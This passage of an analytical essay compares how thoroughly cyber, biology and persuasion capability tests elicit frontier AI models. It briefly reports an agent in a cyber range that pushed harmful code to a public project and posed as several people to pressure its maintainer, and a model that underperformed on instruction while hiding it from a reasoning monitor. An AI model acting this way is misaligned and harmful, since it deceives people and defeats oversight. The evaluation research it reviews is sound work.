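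In the worst case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project, then posed as several people to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The agents were trying to solve the challenge, and in some attempts a faulty prompt had led them to believe that it had no permitted solution. A broken task can therefore lead to dangerous behavior as well as wrong scores.

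AISI is equipping its ranges with finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules. Each measure adds engineering work, and network controls may also make the test less realistic, since a human attacker can use the whole internet. Reviewing the 122 attempts took several days of automated scans and expert analysis. A training run with thousands of attempts per batch would need fully automated monitoring, or an environment so closed that agents can't reach anyone outside it.

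Any biology experiment with hazardous material also has containment costs. Written biology tests avoid almost all of these costs, but a realistic cyber test needs an agent that can act. As cyber ranges come closer to real attacks, cyber testing loses some of its advantage in cost and speed.

### Finding and repairing a bad grader

People who think cyber capabilities are easier to elicit can fairly reply that researchers found the errors in CyberGym by inspecting and running code. Wang and colleagues reran inputs on later versions of the software and replaced incomplete repairs. Ding and Wu built inputs to confirm some suspected faults. Xiaomi wrote a different rule and corrected the benchmark before using it. None of them had to wait for an experiment, and anyone with the software can repeat their checks.

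A faulty biology proxy is harder to expose. In the laboratory trial that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, the computer-based part of the test gave overly generous marks for choosing materials. This came to light only because people went on to do the laboratory work and recorded what they used.

However, a grader may go unchecked even when checking it is possible. Ding and Wu published their audit 17 months after CyberGym appeared, and by then AI companies had used the benchmark to report the abilities of new models. Rerunning code also can't settle every dispute. It shows whether a program crashes, but deciding whether two crashes share a cause can take expert judgement.

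Rerunning a cyber range can't show whether it resembles a real company's network. To find out, evaluators need authorised tests on live networks, which serve the same purpose as laboratory trials in biology. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of 8,000 machines in which a team of AI agents outperformed nine of ten human testers. Comparing the same agents' results on a range and on a live network would show how well the range predicts real performance.

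## How deeply each risk domain is elicited in practice

If automatic grading makes cyber capabilities easier to elicit, we would expect evaluators to elicit them more thoroughly than biological or persuasive ones. Published safety tests from autumn 2026 only partly support this. Anthropic uses far more tasks to test cyber than biology or persuasion, but it makes slightly more attempts per task in biology and persuasion, and it reports no fine-tuning or scaffold search in any of these domains.

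The most detailed account is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The table covers the tests Anthropic used to judge risk. A *helpful-only* version lacks most or all of the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

| | Cyber | Biology | Influence campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Target software in a container | Web search and research tools for experts; a GPU and scientific software for design tasks | Simulated social media with posting, account and tracking tools |
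| Refusals removed? | Final model with safeguards off | Helpful-only for expert tests and most tests on known threats; final model for design tasks | Helpful-only |
| Attempts per task | 5 on two tests; not reported on two | 8 on design and prediction tasks; not reported on others | 8 |
| Budget per attempt | 300 turns on one test, 2 or 6 hours on another; tokens not reported | 1 to 2 million tokens on design and prediction tasks | Not reported |
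| Fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scaffold search | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Expert hours | Not reported | 16 hours for one team exercise; otherwise not reported | Not reported |

Anthropic released a successor in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the same three domains among the topics of the successor's system card.

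Anthropic mostly reports the average or median of these attempts rather than the best result. Extra attempts therefore make the score more precise but don't show what an attacker could achieve by retrying until something worked.

Anthropic also did more to remove refusals in biology and influence than in cyber. It ran the cyber tests on the final model, which refused 90% of malicious coding requests in a separate test. Refusals can't have mattered much on the Firefox test, where the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, but Anthropic doesn't report how often they occurred on the other cyber tests. However, Anthropic suspects that the helpful-only version, with refusals removed, had somewhat worse scientific judgement than the final model, so the experts who worked with it may not have seen everything the model can do.

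Cyber leads most clearly in the number of graded tasks. Anthropic's four cyber tests contain about 1,790 targets, and the model made about 2,360 graded attempts at them, counting only one attempt per target where Anthropic doesn't give a number. The biological design and prediction tasks account for 56 attempts and the influence campaigns for 48. Biology also has question sets and expert exercises, but far fewer long, automatically graded tasks.

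In one cyber test, ExploitBench, Anthropic used the grader during each attempt as well as after it. The test awards up to 16 flags for progress towards taking control of a browser's JavaScript engine. Whenever the model stopped before gaining full control, the software prompted it to keep trying. This raised the average from 11.8 flags to 12.6, a modest gain for very little effort.

Biology had a similar task, run with the company Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model had to design RNA sequences that would score well on an undisclosed laboratory measure. In one version, Anthropic gave it eight reports by an earlier model, with their scores, and asked it to improve on them. Mythos 5.1 did better on every measure, although it had twice as many tokens and twelve times as long to use its tools. Anthropic could give this feedback because Dyno already had the laboratory data.

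AISI's work is better evidence that evaluators elicit cyber capabilities more deeply. AISI gave agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt on cyber tasks, 25 to 50 times the budget for Anthropic's biological design tasks. The organisations and models differ, but no published test of dangerous biology covered in these documents had a budget close to that.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles refusals differently, counting every refusal in biology as a correct answer to get an upper limit on how much refusals could be lowering the score. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold that OpenAI uses as a warning sign. Those percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or partial answers. The model therefore got 38 of the other 44 questions right, or 86%, and would probably have passed the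 threshold if it had not refused, unless the refused questions were much harder.

The adjustment can't correct for weak prompts or short attempts. OpenAI says it tried various prompts and scaffolds where relevant, but describes its results as a lower bound on capability because fine-tuning, longer attempts or a different scaffold could elicit more.

### The record in 2025

The difference between domains looked larger a year earlier. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the testing practices of seven AI companies. It found that Anthropic used pass@30 on CTFs but pass@5 on a long virology test. The model therefore had six times as many attempts at each cyber task, and one success was enough to count a task as solved.

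Thirty attempts is also the most in Wei and colleagues' list of earlier cyber evaluations, and the five in Anthropic's 2026 tests are near the bottom of that list's range. The change from pass@30 to average scores matters even more than the change in the number of attempts. A task that a model solves on 5% of attempts has a 79% chance of being solved under pass@30, but earns only 5% of full credit in an average. The newer scores therefore measure reliability better but are less informative about what an attacker could achieve by persisting.

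The number of attempts can be a misleading measure of how deeply a capability was elicited. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI used pass@12 for CTFs, which gives credit if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions, which takes the most common of 32 answers. The biology questions got more attempts, but no grader picked out a correct one. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. It would almost certainly get credit under pass@12, but under consensus@32 the wrong answer would win about nine times in ten, and more attempts would lower the model's score.

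Both companies tested helpful-only models, and neither reported fine-tuning for a particular domain. The survey found no mention of repeated attempts or special model versions at Google DeepMind or Meta, and no reported tests at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss, published the following month, remains unusual because they trained a model for both biology and cyber.

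*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the biology and chemistry evaluations in reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against 23 reporting criteria. No company fully described how it had elicited its model, gave an example question or said what result would have changed its conclusions. Reed et al. chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry probably did worse.

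Small choices about a test's format can hide progress between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues didn't review cyber reports, so their findings don't show whether companies describe elicitation better in those reports.

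### Why the tests differ

The lack of reliable graders explains part of the difference. Anthropic's highest threshold for manipulation depends partly on whether a person comes to trust the model and whether changes in belief last. Its influence test can't measure trust or lasting changes in belief because another Claude model plays the social media users. In biology, Anthropic plans to retire an automated DNA-design test because the scoring may reject workable designs and accept ones that would fail in a laboratory.

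Expert graders are expensive and often disagree. Anthropic asked specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them, on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). Two of the three chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. An evaluator would need many more experts to tell from such ratings whether a new prompt had made the model more helpful.

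Cyber grading isn't fully automatic either. In ExploitGym, a program confirms that the model has captured a secret flag, but a language model then decides whether the attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's tests, the same model carried out the attack and judged it.

Company priorities also have an effect, most visibly in persuasion. OpenAI's system card rates Astra on biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It doesn't rate persuasion, which OpenAI's original 2023 framework tracked. Google DeepMind (2025) added a capability level for harmful manipulation that September, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists it alongside cyber and weapons risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) names it as one of four risk domains. Anthropic tracks it too. All three companies face the same difficulty in grading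 persuasion, so the lack of a grader alone can't explain why only OpenAI leaves it out.

Secrecy may make biology tests look shallower than they are. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) advise companies to leave out details that could help someone misuse a model, so companies may have used methods they didn't report. But secrecy doesn't explain much in Anthropic's case, since the company gives token budgets for its biology tests but not for its cyber tests.

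Evaluators also have little reason to push harder on a test a model already passes, and every domain now has such tests. Anthropic has dropped CyberGym, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI thinks two of its four biology tests for the lower threshold may no longer be informative. In Anthropic's influence test, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios.

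Replacing a cyber test is comparatively easy. ExploitGym, for example, has 869 tasks built from public records of known flaws. In biology, OpenAI has added three tests in which a model predicts the results of experiments that have already been done, so OpenAI can grade the answers automatically. Anthropic would probably need human participants to replace the influence test with a more realistic one.

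### What a low score can rule out

A model's success at a task is good evidence that it has the ability, even if evaluators put little effort into eliciting it, provided the grade is correct and the model didn't cheat. Elicitation depth matters mainly when a company uses a low score to argue that a model is safe.

Suppose a company worries about any model that could score above 50% on a cyber or biology test. Its model scores 40% in cyber and 30% in biology. From experience with earlier models, the company estimates how much a determined team could raise each score. All the figures in this table are invented, and the last row assumes that the possible gains follow a bell curve.

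| | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation so far | Fine-tuning, scaffold search, 50 attempts per task | One prompt, five attempts per task |
| Measured score | 40% | 30% |
| Expected gain from more work | 3 points | 15 points |
| Standard deviation of that gain | 3 points | 10 points |
| Chance of exceeding 50% | 1% | 31% |

Biology has the lower score but is far more likely to be over its threshold, so a company that compared only the measured scores would worry about the wrong domain. The two thresholds may also represent very different amounts of harm, so the scores wouldn't show which risk is greater even if both domains were well elicited.

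Estimating the remaining gain is the hardest part of this calculation. In cyber, evaluators can draw on many studies of search, longer attempts and training, but for frontier models in biology they have little beyond the gpt-oss work, which used a model now well behind the frontier.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of Anthropic's tests, raises this problem for the RNA design task. People who took the test had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, which the review prices at $50. At the review's estimate of $150 to $250 an hour for specialists, the human effort was worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much, though the review puts the difference at two to ten times. The model's score might have kept rising with a larger budget. The review still agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new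 weapon.

Anthropic's comments also suggest that the remaining gain from better elicitation is uncertain but limited. Anthropic calls getting the most scientific help from the model "a challenging and error-prone process", even for experienced researchers. Better prompts and scaffolds reduced some of the model's weaknesses, but even after persistent effort it still lacked original ideas and some knowledge.

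A model might also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. Astra was following instructions, so these results show that it can hide its ability, not that it would do so without being told to. Training against a grader is one defence, and it recovered much of the hidden ability in the password-locked models. Evaluators can use this defence more widely in cyber than in biology.

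Companies can reduce the danger of a misleadingly low score by assuming that a model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic technical training produce a known weapon, but applies safeguards as if it could. OpenAI likewise treats Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Elicitation then matters mainly for judging whether a model has reached the next threshold. Anthropic is less cautious about manipulation. The helpful-only model scored in the top tier's range, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive and did not say it would treat the model as having reached that tier. The released version does refuse to run manipulation campaigns.

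### Whether attackers have the same limits

Many attackers have no grader either, and a novice probably writes worse prompts than a professional evaluator. If attackers can't optimise a model for biology, testing it with light elicitation may realistically show what they could do with it. Heavy elicitation would then be right for cyber, where attackers can check their results, and excessive elsewhere.

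AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent attackers with different levels of technical skill, expert knowledge and computing power. If an evaluator can bring out a dangerous ability only by fine-tuning the model, that helps show which attackers could use it.

The argument works well for novices, who in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with AI than the models did alone. But once a skilled group has found a good scaffold or fine-tuned an open-weight model, less skilled attackers can copy the result with almost no effort.

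A well-funded group with a laboratory, staff and materials can test a model's suggestions, which gives it a better grader than most evaluators have. Anthropic's higher biological threshold explicitly concerns a well-resourced team that lacks only a few world-leading specialists. CSIS makes the general point that attackers start with different resources, and that AI matters most when it supplies what they are missing.

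Legitimate research shows how a laboratory helps researchers find the few AI-generated designs that work. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, of which 16, or about 5%, worked. The study required experts, specially trained models and extensive screening, so it doesn't show what a novice could do.

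Such a group would still learn slowly. If it could test 100 designs every two weeks (an invented figure), it would have 2,600 results after a year. Wei and colleagues' scaffold search needs about that many grades for ten candidates, and a program can provide them in hours. The group would also have to pay for materials and avoid attracting attention. Biology therefore remains harder to optimise, but an evaluator who uses a few prompts does not reproduce the threat posed by a year of laboratory work.

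A persuasion campaign may have a bigger advantage over evaluators. It can send different messages to different people and count who clicks, signs up or gives money, without asking anyone's consent. If 2% of people respond to one message, detecting an improvement to 2.4% would take about 21,000 people per message by the usual statistical standards. A campaign that reached a million people could compare more than 40 messages.

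Responses such as clicks are an imperfect grade, since a click doesn't show that someone will vote differently or has changed their mind for good. But advertisers routinely compare ads by the responses they get, and a political campaign could do the same with its messages. An AI company that tests its model only on simulated users may be using a weaker grader than its likely attackers have.

Attackers also benefit from skills that carry over from training on programming, mathematics and computer use. Dyno's RNA task, for example, depends heavily on data analysis and building machine-learning models. Mythos 5.1 matched the best people Dyno had tested on the task since 2018, though Anthropic reports no training for it.

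Training a model to program might improve its biology abilities even if the company doesn't change its biology data. This makes old biology results unreliable, so the company needs to repeat the tests even after training that seems unrelated to biology. It doesn't by itself make a lightly elicited test of the current model misleading, because the evaluator gets the same general skills as the attacker.

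### What better evidence would cost

Publishing scores at several budgets would help readers judge whether a model could have scored higher with a larger one. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR explains that a score at a single budget is enough only if a larger budget would barely change it. Otherwise, an evaluator should report how the score rises with the budget. Anthropic does a minimal version of this for ExploitGym by reporting results after two hours and after six.

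The cost depends mostly on grading. METR notes that scoring intermediate results within an attempt is difficult unless checking is very cheap, and that the budget should include experiments as well as computing. For the RNA task, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens would cost at most about $500 per attempt at the review's price, or $4,000 for eight attempts, which is a small sum for a frontier AI company. A persuasion study needs 2,450 people per group to detect a two-point difference, so testing five budgets would take 12,250 participants.

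When a curve levels off, either the model or the judge may have reached its limit, as on HealthBench. Experts could find out which by re-marking a sample of answers from the smallest and largest budgets, though this would take some of their time.

Clearer reporting takes less effort. Under the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a company should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, how it elicited the model's capabilities and how many times it ran the test. A three-page template covers these and other details. For sensitive material, the company can show the full details to an independent organisation and publish that organisation's statement. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a company could score well by accurately describing a poor test.

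AISI's own protocol is a checklist for running the experiments. Researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot, keep test material out of their development data, and record the methods that failed as well as those that worked. They also look for obvious faults, such as an agent misusing its tools, before concluding that a model lacks an ability. This takes staff time but no new technology. AISI admits that elicitation remains partly a craft, and that methods that work for one model or task often fail for another.

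Companies could also set lower warning levels where elicitation is shallow. In the invented example, keeping the chance of missing a dangerous model below 5% would mean acting at a score of about 42% in cyber but only 19% in biology. The measured scores of 40% in cyber and 30% in biology would then trigger safeguards only in biology. Some of those safeguards would be unnecessary, and much of the burden would fall on legitimate researchers. Anthropic already accepts a similar trade-off in cyber, where its filters for Fable 5.1 block some harmless work to leave a wider safety margin.

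Better biology proxies would make such wide margins less necessary, but they are slow to build. Dyno's tasks required unpublished experimental data, and 57 specialists took the RNA test over several years to provide a human comparison. The outside review recommends more automated tests, more experts and an independent assessment of Anthropic's biology results. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the exercises that Anthropic mainly relied on for its conclusion.

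Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation and minimizing the risk of under-elicitation. They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The methods mentioned in the Code include fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and more computing power at inference.

The Code sets no fixed number of attempts or tokens, so how much testing it requires depends on which attackers a company considers. A company that plans only for novices can justify much lighter biology tests than one that also plans for a funded laboratory. The Code also requires signatories, including OpenAI, to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, although OpenAI's own framework no longer tracks persuasion. To match a campaign that can measure thousands of real responses, a company would need large studies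 with human participants. This makes the Code's standard most expensive to meet for manipulation, where companies currently do the least realistic testing.
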